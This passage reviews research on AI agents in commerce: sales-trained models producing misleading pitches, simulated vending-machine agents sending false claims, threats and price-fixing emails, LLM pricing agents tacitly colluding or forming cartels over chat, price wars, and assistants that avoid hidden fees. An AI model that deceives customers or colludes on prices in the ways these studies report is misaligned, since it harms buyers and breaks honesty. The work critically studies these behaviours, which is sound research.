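El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to sell also teaches it to mislead. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of electronics from Amazon. A model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons.

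The models were tested on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product description and flagged misrepresentation. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as silicone when the description did not mention the material. The models were instructed throughout to stay truthful.

| Model and training | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
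|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou summarise this as a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Each percentage is the average of three runs of the checker. In two of them, the checker flagged 2.54% of the Llama model's pitches both before and after this training, so the whole increase comes from the third. Misrepresentation rose more with Qwen, but its sales barely improved, so there is little sign of a trade-off between honesty and sales.

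The evidence is stronger in a repeat that described the simulated customers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Training Llama on pitches and reasons raised misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, an increase of only about 11 misleading pitches per thousand. Every run of the checker after training gave a higher figure than any run before. Training for sales can apparently increase deception, but in these experiments it did so far less than changing a model's instructions did in the credence-goods market.

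#### Incentives without instructions or training

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of incentives alone. It analyses 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents, typically four at a time, run competing vending machines at one location for a year. The agents start with $500, buy stock, set prices and can trade with each other. Their instructions told them to make a profit and neither encouraged nor discouraged deception. The study covers 20 simulated years and 13 models.

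The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to coordinate prices. They found that 12.6% of the emails were misaligned (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 16.6%), and every simulated year had at least one. About 65% of the misaligned emails involved false claims, which the researchers could often check against the simulation's records, and about 21% concerned collusion.

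An agent can make a false claim without intending to deceive. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 218 of the misaligned emails and confirmed bad intent in only 33, mostly about collusion. They confirmed it for none of the 131 false claims among the 218. But the reasoning behind 69 emails that had passed the other checks showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something. These counts are minimums because summaries can omit intent.

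Many of the false claims look like carelessness. In 137 cases, an agent misstated a payment that it could have looked up in its bank records, and in 73% of those cases it had read the records within the previous simulated day. A false statement about stock or payment can cost a buyer the same whether it is a lie or an error, but a fine would do less to prevent errors than to prevent lies.

Deception also seemed to spread between agents. If a rival had recently sent an agent a misaligned email, the odds that the agent's next email to that rival was misaligned were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. Agents short of stock also sent more misaligned emails, although this result weakened when other models classified the emails. More capable models were neither better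 nor worse than the rest.

These are correlations, and a difficult stretch of business could cause both sides to send bad emails. A cleaner test would change one incentive and keep everything else fixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs each task that pressures an agent with a version that has the same goal but no pressure. It also evaluates each claim when the agent makes it, because an agent may mislead someone halfway through a task and correct itself before the end. An earlier benchmark, KnownLieBench, studies deception under conflicting incentives.

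### Whether simulated markets measure deception

A language model may treat a simulated market as a game in which bluffing is allowed, and the experiments give it some reason to. The instructions in TruthMarketTwin told sellers that they could advertise any quality, and listed the profit from passing off low-quality goods as high-quality. Erlei and Meub called the two sides Player A and Player B and told the model to stay in character. A model that cheats Player B might still be honest with a customer who needs a working boiler. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would in a real shop.

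Another objection is that simulated customers are not people. El and Zou addressed this by asking people to choose between pitches from the original Llama model and the version trained on customers' reasons. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive, but few pitches contained false claims, so it does not show that those claims persuaded anyone. El and Zou also argue that the objection matters less if AI agents do the buying, because a simulated customer then resembles a real one. But their simulated customers were models imitating people, and an agent shopping for someone else may react differently.

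The measurements also have weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' study, one researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and the AI classifier found only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned. Two other models repeated the whole analysis and gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%, so the overall figure does not depend on one classifier, though all three could miss the same emails. In El and Zou's study, people agreed with the checker on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches are too few to validate changes of less than one percentage point.

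The exact rates of deception are therefore poor predictions for real markets. Large differences within one simulation are more reliable, because both sides of the comparison share the same artificial setting. The clearest example is undertreatment, which fell from nearly 100% to 2% when GPT-5.1 received fairness instructions, though this result comes from a single model. The objection about bluffing also doesn't apply to the weakness of Agent Bazaar's buyers, since a lie affects them the same way whether the seller chose to lie or a researcher programmed it to.

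Lei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues that also supports warrants. AI sellers traded with human buyers and advertised deceptively when ratings were the only protection. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The human buyers make the result more convincing, but the sellers were language models in an experimental market, with no real business to lose.

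## Prices set by AI agents: collusion and price wars

A seller can describe its products honestly and still overcharge for them. Competition normally limits prices, because customers who find a better offer go elsewhere. But in several experiments, AI pricing agents kept prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to and they could not talk to each other. In another experiment, the agents undercut each other until most of them went bankrupt.

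Many online shops already let software change their prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that repricing programs are widespread on Amazon's marketplace, where much of the price competition is therefore between programs. Traditional repricers follow rules that sellers choose, such as staying five cents below the cheapest rival. According to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), services such as Seller Snap, Feedvisor and Aura now offer modes in which AI replaces these rules entirely, and Amazon's own assistant for sellers can change prices if the seller approves.

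### A pricing game with two sellers

Suppose two companies make rival brands of soap. A bar costs either company $1 to supply, and 100 people a week consider buying one. Some people like one brand better, so the dearer brand loses some customers but not all. The number who buy a brand is

100 × e^((2 − its price)/0.25) ÷ (the sum of e^((2 − price)/0.25) for both brands + 1)

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. This formula has the same form as the one for agents' choices in the ACES shopping experiments, and several of the pricing experiments below use it with these numbers. It gives the following results, with prices rounded to the nearest cent:

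| Prices | Bars sold | Weekly profits | People who buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $1.47 | 47 each | $22.30 each | 6 |
| Both $1.92 | 36 each | $33.75 each | 27 |
| One $1.66, the other $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41.17 and $19.99 | 16 |

A single owner of both brands would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. Two separate owners have a reason to charge less. If both start at $1.92, one of them can earn an extra $7.42 a week by cutting its price to $1.66. The other then does better by cutting too, and so on. At $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. (If customers saw no difference between the brands, the cheaper one would get all the sales, and the competitive price would fall to about $1.)

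The companies can avoid this if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose each charges $1.92 as long as the other does, but goes back to $1.47 for ever after any cut. Undercutting then gains $7.42 in the first week and loses $11.45 in every later one. As in the game about manipulating AI agents, let δ be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to a seller today. Both companies keep the high price if

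δ ≥ 7.42 ÷ (7.42 + 11.45) = 0.39

Nearly every real company is more patient than that. This is tacit collusion, because neither side has to propose anything to the other. There is no agreement between them, and competition law mostly targets agreements.

### Learning algorithms that retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple algorithms can learn this behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge after every combination of last round's prices. The score estimates how much profit will follow, now and later. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same method and give its updating rule:

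new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

Suppose both soap makers charge $1.92 and one program's score for cutting to $1.66 is $650. The program tries the cut and earns $41. If its rival usually retaliates after a cut, the best score in the new situation might be only $500. The score for cutting then falls to 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41 + 475), or about $630. After enough cuts like this, the program stops cutting its price.

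Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, each program learned to respond to a price cut with a disproportionately large cut of its own. The threat of a price war kept prices high. These retaliatory cuts faded over several rounds.

This learning is slow. Keppo and colleagues treat two Q-learning programs as trained once their preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to complete that many rounds.

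### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no training in the particular market, because its training text already includes a great deal about prices and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 setting the price for each of two firms. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

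The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. One version repeated that profit was important and warned against actions that would undermine it. The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that the cheaper firm usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

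Each version ran 21 times. Prices in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the profit version, which brought the firms close to monopoly profits. Some of its prices were above the monopoly level, which hurts sellers as well as buyers. When asked, the agents with the profit version consistently agreed that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, so they had not overlooked the advantage of being cheaper.

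When the two firms used different versions, both still priced above the competitive level, but the firm with the profit version charged more and earned less than its rival. A merchant who picked the wrong wording could therefore lose money without knowing why. Asking the model would not help much, since GPT-4 answered a question about collusion with a promise not to take part in it.

Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when they used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. But the strength of the effect depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit version led to prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs and above the monopoly level in about 5%. With the other version, prices were above the competitive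 level in 29% of runs, and the average price was below it.

#### Worries about price wars

Agents may keep prices high because they fear retaliation, or because they fail to notice that a cut would be profitable. To test for fear of retaliation, Fish and colleagues went back to rounds 2 to 13 of the finished runs, erased an agent's notes, replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. They did this with three different sentences for both agents in all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices.

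Prices rose by an average of 3.9 cents in a market where the monopoly price is 92 cents above cost. The increase was 2 cents for agents with the profit version and 6 cents for the others, probably because the profit version already made agents less likely to cut prices. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by about 4 cents. Both tests erased the agents' notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

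Worry about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but it may be a small one. The gap between the competitive and monopoly prices is 45 cents. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, though 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But the test measured only the next price, so it could miss an effect that builds up over many rounds.

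The agents responded only weakly to each other's prices. With the profit version, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, which would grow to about 2 cents if the rival kept its price down. That would not deter price cuts in the soap market, where a company that permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would face a rival at about $1.87 and earn $39 a week instead of $34. These are average responses to mostly ordinary price changes, so the agents might react more strongly to a large cut. But they seem to have kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because they had experienced one.

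### How robust the high prices are

Fish and colleagues' main experiment had two sellers with identical software. Keppo and colleagues varied both the number of sellers and whether their software was identical, using a freely available version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market. They set each agent's patience by stating a value of δ in its instructions, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each market ran for up to 1,000 rounds and stopped early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. They did ten runs of each kind.

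Two short-sighted agents settled at $1.47, exactly the competitive price, while two patient ones settled at $1.80. This is good evidence that the high prices were not merely due to the model's failure to find the competitive price.

#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows. However, they measured every increase against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The table gives both prices, calculated from the demand formula, and the increase over the correct competitive price.

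| Patient agents | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Actual price | Increase as reported | Increase over the correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price. With four, prices were as far above the competitive level as with two, and with five they were still well above it. The figure for five is an underestimate. Those agents' prices never came close enough together to meet the stopping rule, so the researchers recorded only the lowest price in the final round. More sellers do make collusion harder, as prices took an average of 195 rounds to settle with two agents and 542 with four. But even with five, prices did not reach the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

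#### Different goals and information

Collusion was weaker when two agents had different goals or information. Keppo and colleagues also ran these tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. The table shows how far the average price was from $1.47.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
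| Both short-sighted | 0% | −29% |

A seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. Keppo and colleagues add this to the formula for δ through the probability ρ that the rival detects a cut. For the soap makers, it becomes

δ ≥ 7.42 ÷ (7.42 + ρ × 11.45)

The threshold is still 0.39 if the rival is certain to detect a price cut, but it rises to 0.87 if the rival detects a cut only one time in ten.

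With GPT-5-mini, differences between sellers lowered prices, but the prices were still higher than those set by two identical DeepSeek agents, so variety among sellers probably would not protect buyers from newer models. GPT-5-mini did not collude skilfully, though. Its patient agents charged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price, 64 of the 100 potential soap customers would buy nothing, and each company would earn about $24 a week, barely more than the $22.30 it earns under competition. Its short-sighted agents charged too little, only slightly more than cost.

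#### Different kinds of sellers

Keppo and colleagues also paired the DeepSeek agent with a trained Q-learning program. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning program kept changing its own, and their prices never settled. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program was still learning.

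A difference in ability had no such effect. When a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) competed with one with 14 billion, prices settled 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two large models. In one typical run, the larger model held its price steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The larger model then settled at $1.75, compared with $1.80 for the smaller one, and took more of the sales.

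Human sellers might also disrupt collusion. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a market in which the cheapest of N sellers gets every sale, supply costs nothing and the highest possible price is $1. The AI sellers' strategies are in equilibrium, and one seller then switches to setting prices by hand. The model assumes only that, over time, this seller does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed price. If its earlier profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most

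(1 + ln N) ÷ N

This limit is 85 cents with two sellers but only 33 cents with ten. This is because a seller that learns from results always secures some minimum profit, and the others cannot keep prices high without giving it more than that. The limit falls quickly if several sellers switch, to about 41 cents if three do and 9 cents if five do.

However, prices can stay high with any number of sellers if the AI sellers can recognise who has switched and adapt to it. Laboratory experiments with people are inconclusive. Collina and colleagues cite two in which prices rose as more sellers used AI, and one in which markets with both human and AI sellers had lower prices than markets with only human sellers.

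### Collusion over identical goods

Collusion should be hardest when products are identical, because the slightest price cut then wins all the customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested seven older learning algorithms in such a market, in every possible pairing. After ten million rounds, prices ended near cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

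Whether language models kept prices high in the same market depended on how the researchers connected them to it. Two agents kept prices well above cost when each set a price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. In the other arrangement, each agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program then drew prices at random using those probabilities. Two of these agents soon drove prices down to nearly the lowest possible level.

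Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market with differing products. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, though results varied widely between the five runs of each test. When agents saw the full record and their rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival's behaviour, including remarks about avoiding price wars, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. This fits the finding by Keppo and colleagues that collusion weakens when one seller cannot see the other's prices.

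Sellers can have good reasons to choose the more competitive arrangement. It costs less because it requires far fewer calls to the model. Against four older algorithms, including UCB, it earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning.

High prices can collapse when a rival doesn't cooperate. In one test, a fast-learning algorithm stayed just below the language model's price and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell. But when the rival was a crude rule that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one, the language model matched each increase, and both reached the maximum price by round 21.

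### When agents undercut each other into bankruptcy

In the experiments so far, sellers could lose money without going out of business. Karten and colleagues, who tested buyers' resistance to fraud in a used-car market, also built a market in which firms can fail. Five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day. Each looks at a few firms chosen at random and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market for good.

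The same model ran all five firms, and each model had three runs. When customers compared three firms, the results were:

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Buyers benefited only until the few surviving firms raised their prices to more than three times the cost. Such high prices would normally attract new competitors, but the simulation did not allow any to enter. The Claude firms settled on a steady price and all survived.

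#### Why more comparison made things worse

Karten and colleagues found more bankruptcies when customers compared more firms. This is less surprising given how customers are divided among the firms. The table shows the expected daily sales when all five firms charge different prices.

| Firm | Customers see 1 firm | Customers see 3 firms | Customers see 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
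| Second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A low price wins no extra sales when customers see only one firm. If they see all five, only the cheapest firm sells anything that day, so each firm has a strong reason to undercut the others. Buyer agents would push a market toward the second case, because an agent can check five sellers almost as easily as one.

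The rules of the simulation also made survival difficult, because firms paid a daily tax of 5% of their cash on top of the overheads. A firm that sold nothing, or sold only at cost, would use up its $500 in about 51 days. Some of the bankruptcies would occur in any market with fixed costs, identical products and too many firms.

The researchers tried telling some firms to hold a price above cost and not follow rivals down. When customers compared three firms, giving all five Gemini firms this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate to 0.07, but giving it to only three left the rate above 0.80. When customers compared all five, the rate stayed above 0.65 for every model even when every firm had the instruction. Training worked better for a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, raising its survival rate from 21% to 87%. Untrained firms competing with the trained ones survived 68% of the time, up from zero.

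### What decides between collusion and a price war

The two kinds of experiment differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. The agents in the collusion studies could look back over 100 rounds, long enough to see that a price cut brings retaliation, while Karten and colleagues' firms saw only three days of their own history. In most of the collusion experiments, buyers also saw the products as different, so a firm that charged slightly too much still had customers. In the price war, such a firm could lose all its customers and then run out of cash.

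The number of sellers probably matters less. Both settings included markets with five sellers, and the patient DeepSeek agents still kept prices above the competitive level. Instructions clearly matter, since the same model colluded when told to be patient and competed when told to be short-sighted. The choice of model can matter as much, as the three bankruptcy rates show. But no experiment has gone from one setting to the other by changing one feature at a time, so the importance of each feature is uncertain.

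The Claude firms charged a steady $1.94, although if five firms shared the customers equally, each would cover its overheads at about $1.33. Karten and colleagues treat the steady price as a success, but from the buyers' side it could well be tacit collusion.

Collusion also becomes easier when agents can talk. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated auction in which sellers were meant only to maximise profit and could use an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that none undercut the others. Agents in the vending-machine simulation also tried to collude by email. Such messages at least leave evidence of an agreement, which is missing when agents raise prices without communicating.

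### What buyer agents do to collusion

All the pricing experiments above use a formula or a simple program as the buyer, so they don't directly test how AI buyers would affect collusion. The soap market still gives some idea. Suppose buyer agents are twice as sensitive to price as the current customers, which means changing 0.25 in the demand formula to 0.125.

| | Present customers | Buyer agents |
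|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $1.47 | $1.25 |
| Monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.86 |
| Gain from undercutting for one week | $7.42 | $15.42 |
| Loss in each later week | $11.45 | $24.50 |
| Lowest δ at which sellers keep prices high | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Price-sensitive agents lower the price by 22 cents if the sellers compete, but by only 6 cents if they collude. The agents don't make collusion harder to sustain, because they increase the gain from undercutting and the damage from the price war that follows by almost the same proportion.

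Agents' biases, such as accepting the first proposal they receive, could weaken price competition further. Affonso (2026) argues that platforms and sellers can learn to exploit such biases together without any agreement.

Private deals might do more to break collusion. Calzolari, one of Calvano's co-authors, expects one-to-one deals to replace a single price for everyone when both buyers and sellers use agents. A soap maker could then offer one buyer's agent a discount that the rival soap maker never sees. Under the formula with ρ, hidden cuts make collusion much harder to sustain. But buyers would gain only if their agents bargained well, and buyers' agents in Microsoft's negotiation test captured almost none of the available gain.

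The aims of whoever runs the agent also matter. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the Foster School of Business, describes simulations that combined sellers' pricing algorithms with different recommendation systems, using hotel bookings on Expedia to make the customers realistic. The resulting prices depended heavily on what the recommendation system was designed to achieve. These systems belonged to the platform, whereas a buyer agent is supposed to serve the user. That difference may shrink if the company behind the agent earns a fee on each purchase, as Meta hopes to do with Muse.

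### Evidence from real markets

Companies have begun to set prices with the newer kind of AI. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as examples. Keppo and colleagues consider this use too recent to have produced much public data, so the field evidence comes mainly from older software.

Some evidence from real markets supports the laboratory results. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This matches the finding that one seller with different software can prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because AI could also raise markups by helping a firm judge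 what its customers will pay.

Regulators suspect that a single large firm can also use algorithms to get rivals to raise their prices. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over an alleged secret algorithm. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*, the commission says the algorithm identified products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised Amazon's prices for them and kept the increases once rivals had followed. Amazon rejects the allegations, and the case is still open.

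In a study of Amazon's marketplace, however, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that prices fall in categories where algorithmic pricing is common and shoppers consider few options, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is*. They repeatedly ran nearly 2,400 product searches covering more than two million products. Prices may fall because sellers on Amazon also bid against each other for advertising. Algorithms that learn to avoid bidding wars would lower the sellers' costs, and sellers could pass some of the savings on to buyers. If the result does depend on shoppers considering few options, it may not last once agents compare dozens of products for each shopper.

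## Who keeps the gains once sellers and platforms adapt

An agent that avoids a fee saves its user money, but the seller may then raise its prices, including for people who have no agent. Platforms can also respond by changing how they rank products or by shutting the agent out. In one simulated market, users kept about two thirds of their savings and other customers paid almost nothing extra, but these results depended heavily on how the sellers behaved.

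### How avoiding a fee can raise the price for everyone

Many products have an advertised price plus a fee that careful customers can avoid. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, where the hotel breaks even. Guests who know about the extras can avoid them with $10 worth of inconvenience, so the room effectively costs them $90.

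A rival hotel could charge $100 with free extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges, but it would attract nobody. Guests who missed the warning would choose the first hotel because its $80 price looks lower, and those who heard it would still book there and avoid the extras. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Informed customers are less profitable, so no seller gains by informing them.

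An AI agent can inform customers instead, and can make the extras much easier to avoid. Suppose avoiding them costs a guest with an agent only $1. The hotel now earns $20 only from the other guests, so it breaks even at

room price = 100 − 20 × share of guests without an agent

| Guests with an agent | Room price | Total cost with an agent | Total cost without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | – | $100 |
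| 25% | $85 | $86 | $105 |
| 50% | $90 | $91 | $110 |
| 75% | $95 | $96 | $115 |
| Over 95% | $99 | $100 | $100 |

Each new agent user raises the room price for everyone, including people who already have agents. Once more than 95% of guests have agents, the hotel earns more by cutting the price of the extras to $1, which every guest will pay. If avoiding the extras still cost $10, the hotel would cut their price once more than 50% of guests had agents. Making the extras easier to avoid can therefore make the hidden charge last longer.

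*Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2012) applies the same reasoning to bank accounts. In 2006, insufficient-funds charges brought in more than 30% of British banks' revenue from current accounts. More than three quarters of accounts incurred none of these charges, while about 1.4 million customers paid over £500 each.

British banks mostly offered free accounts to customers in credit. If a bank cannot set a price below zero, it may keep some of the income from charges as profit. In that case, when some customers start avoiding the charges, the bank's profit falls first, and other customers don't pay more until that profit is gone.

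### A simulated car-rental market

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested these predictions in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each seller listed a rate of about $70 a day, although a rental cost it $80, and made up the difference with two fees:

- A refuelling fee of up to $15 applied unless the renter filled the tank before returning the car, which no software could do for them.
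- An optional extra of up to $12 came already ticked. The renter paid for it unless someone cancelled it online before a deadline hidden in the contract. An assistant could do this with the renter's approval.

Renters had appointments and errands to fit into the day, and sometimes forgot to refuel or cancel. Anyone who failed to get a car paid $120 for taxis.

Each period, a seller saw its accounts and a pricing tool's advice, then set its rate and fees. It also chose how prominently to show the fees and whether to make cancellation harder. Sellers did not know which renters had assistants.

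The researchers ran each market for eight periods without assistants, saved its state, and continued it for 24 more periods in several versions. One version still had no assistants. In two others, half the renters received assistants that could act for them, and sellers could adapt in one but not the other. A tenth of the renters never received an assistant in any version. All versions used the same renters, schedules and random draws to limit the role of chance.

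Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers' choices were frozen, but $8.70 when sellers could adapt. The table compares the results for the last eight periods, averaged over 30 markets, with a forecast from a version that used simple programs instead of language models.

| Change per day | Forecast | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' saving after sellers adapt | $5.60 | $8.70 | $7.30 to $10.10 |
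| Rise in the rental rate | $9.60 | $4.40 | $2.60 to $6.20 |
| Extra spending by people without assistants | $3.60 | $0.40 | −$0.60 to $1.30 |

Sellers charged everyone a higher rate but lowered or dropped their fees. Dropping a fee removes it for all customers, so the share of rentals on which people without assistants paid for the optional extra fell by 30 percentage points. Their savings roughly cancelled out the higher rate.

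About $5.00 of the users' remaining savings came from smaller bills. The other $3.70 came from getting a car at all, because renters without assistants failed to book one on about 15% of days. Sellers can hardly take back this second part, but it may not apply to real people, who are probably better at booking a car than these simulated renters.

The near-zero effect on people without assistants is also less settled than the interval suggests. In the first ten markets, they paid $1.71 more (interval $0.10 to $3.32 more). In the next 20, they paid $0.28 less (interval $1.42 less to $0.86 more). The researchers committed to combining the two batches before they ran the second, so they did not pick the more favourable result. But the first batch alone would have suggested some harm.

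#### Why sellers' behaviour decides who pays

Huang and Xiao also varied who played each role. The table shows six of their seven versions. "Fees at stake" means the daily fees that people without assistants paid in the version of the market where nobody had one.

| Version of the market | Fees at stake | Change in spending by people without assistants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programs in every role | $12.70 | +$3.60 | $3.30 to $3.90 |
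| Main version | $12.70 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 to $1.30 |
| Language-model sellers, simple renters who do not read terms | $14.60 | +$5.60 | includes zero |
| A different language model in every role | $2–6 | −$4.70 | −$6.70 to −$2.70 |
| A different model for the sellers only | $2–6 | −$2.70 | −$8.90 to $3.50 |
| Pricing tool sets the fees | $2–6 | −$2.60 | −$7.20 to $2.00 |

People without assistants tended to lose where fees were high and gain where they were low, although only the first and fourth results are statistically clear. Only the seller model changed between the main version and the fifth, so the difference between their results can't be due to the assistants. The new sellers charged no fees 87% of the time, compared with 19% in the main version.

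Fees also nearly disappeared when the pricing tool set them, because the tool stops recommending a charge that too many customers avoid. Users' savings then fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day, averaged over all 24 periods. Much of what an assistant saves its user comes from avoiding fees, so it saves less once sellers stop charging them.

The size of the fees alone doesn't determine how much rates rise, however. The first two versions had the same fees at stake, but the simple programs raised their rates by more than twice as much as the language models did.

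#### How a phone call can defeat an assistant

Renters without an assistant cancelled the optional extra in time on 36% of rentals. The rate rose to 93% with an assistant that only gave advice, and to 97% with one that could act for them. But if a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate with an assistant was at most 13%, so a seller could protect most of its fee income by adding that condition to the contract.

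In the main version, sellers rarely obstructed cancellation. The average number doing so in any way was only about 0.33 out of six. Sellers that disclosed both fees and obstructed nothing could display a transparency badge, which was worth about $6.50 to a renter, so a seller that obstructed cancellation gave up that advantage.

Real sellers may be more tempted to obstruct cancellation than the simulated ones were. The simulated renters opened the terms on 83% of days, whereas a study of real shoppers found that at most 1% open a licence agreement. When the simulation used simple renters who never read the terms, half the sellers' shops obstructed cancellation. The badge was also worth only about $2 to an assistant, so sellers would have less reason to keep it if assistants chose the car. But an assistant that can make phone calls might get around the obstruction.

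### Fees that nobody can avoid

Sellers who use drip pricing reveal compulsory fees only late in the purchase. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which 1,608 people bought gift cards with real money. Drip pricing raised the average price they paid for the same cards by up to about 10%. An assistant that pointed out a cheaper identical card made overpayment 63% less common, which made transparent pricing more profitable for the seller than drip pricing.

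Customers who buy from such a seller have to pay the fee, whereas they can decline the hotel's extras. An assistant helps by sending them to a cheaper seller, which rewards sellers whose prices are honest. If sellers responded by showing full prices, people without assistants would benefit too. But the researchers set the prices and displays, so the experiment shows what would be profitable, not what real sellers would do.

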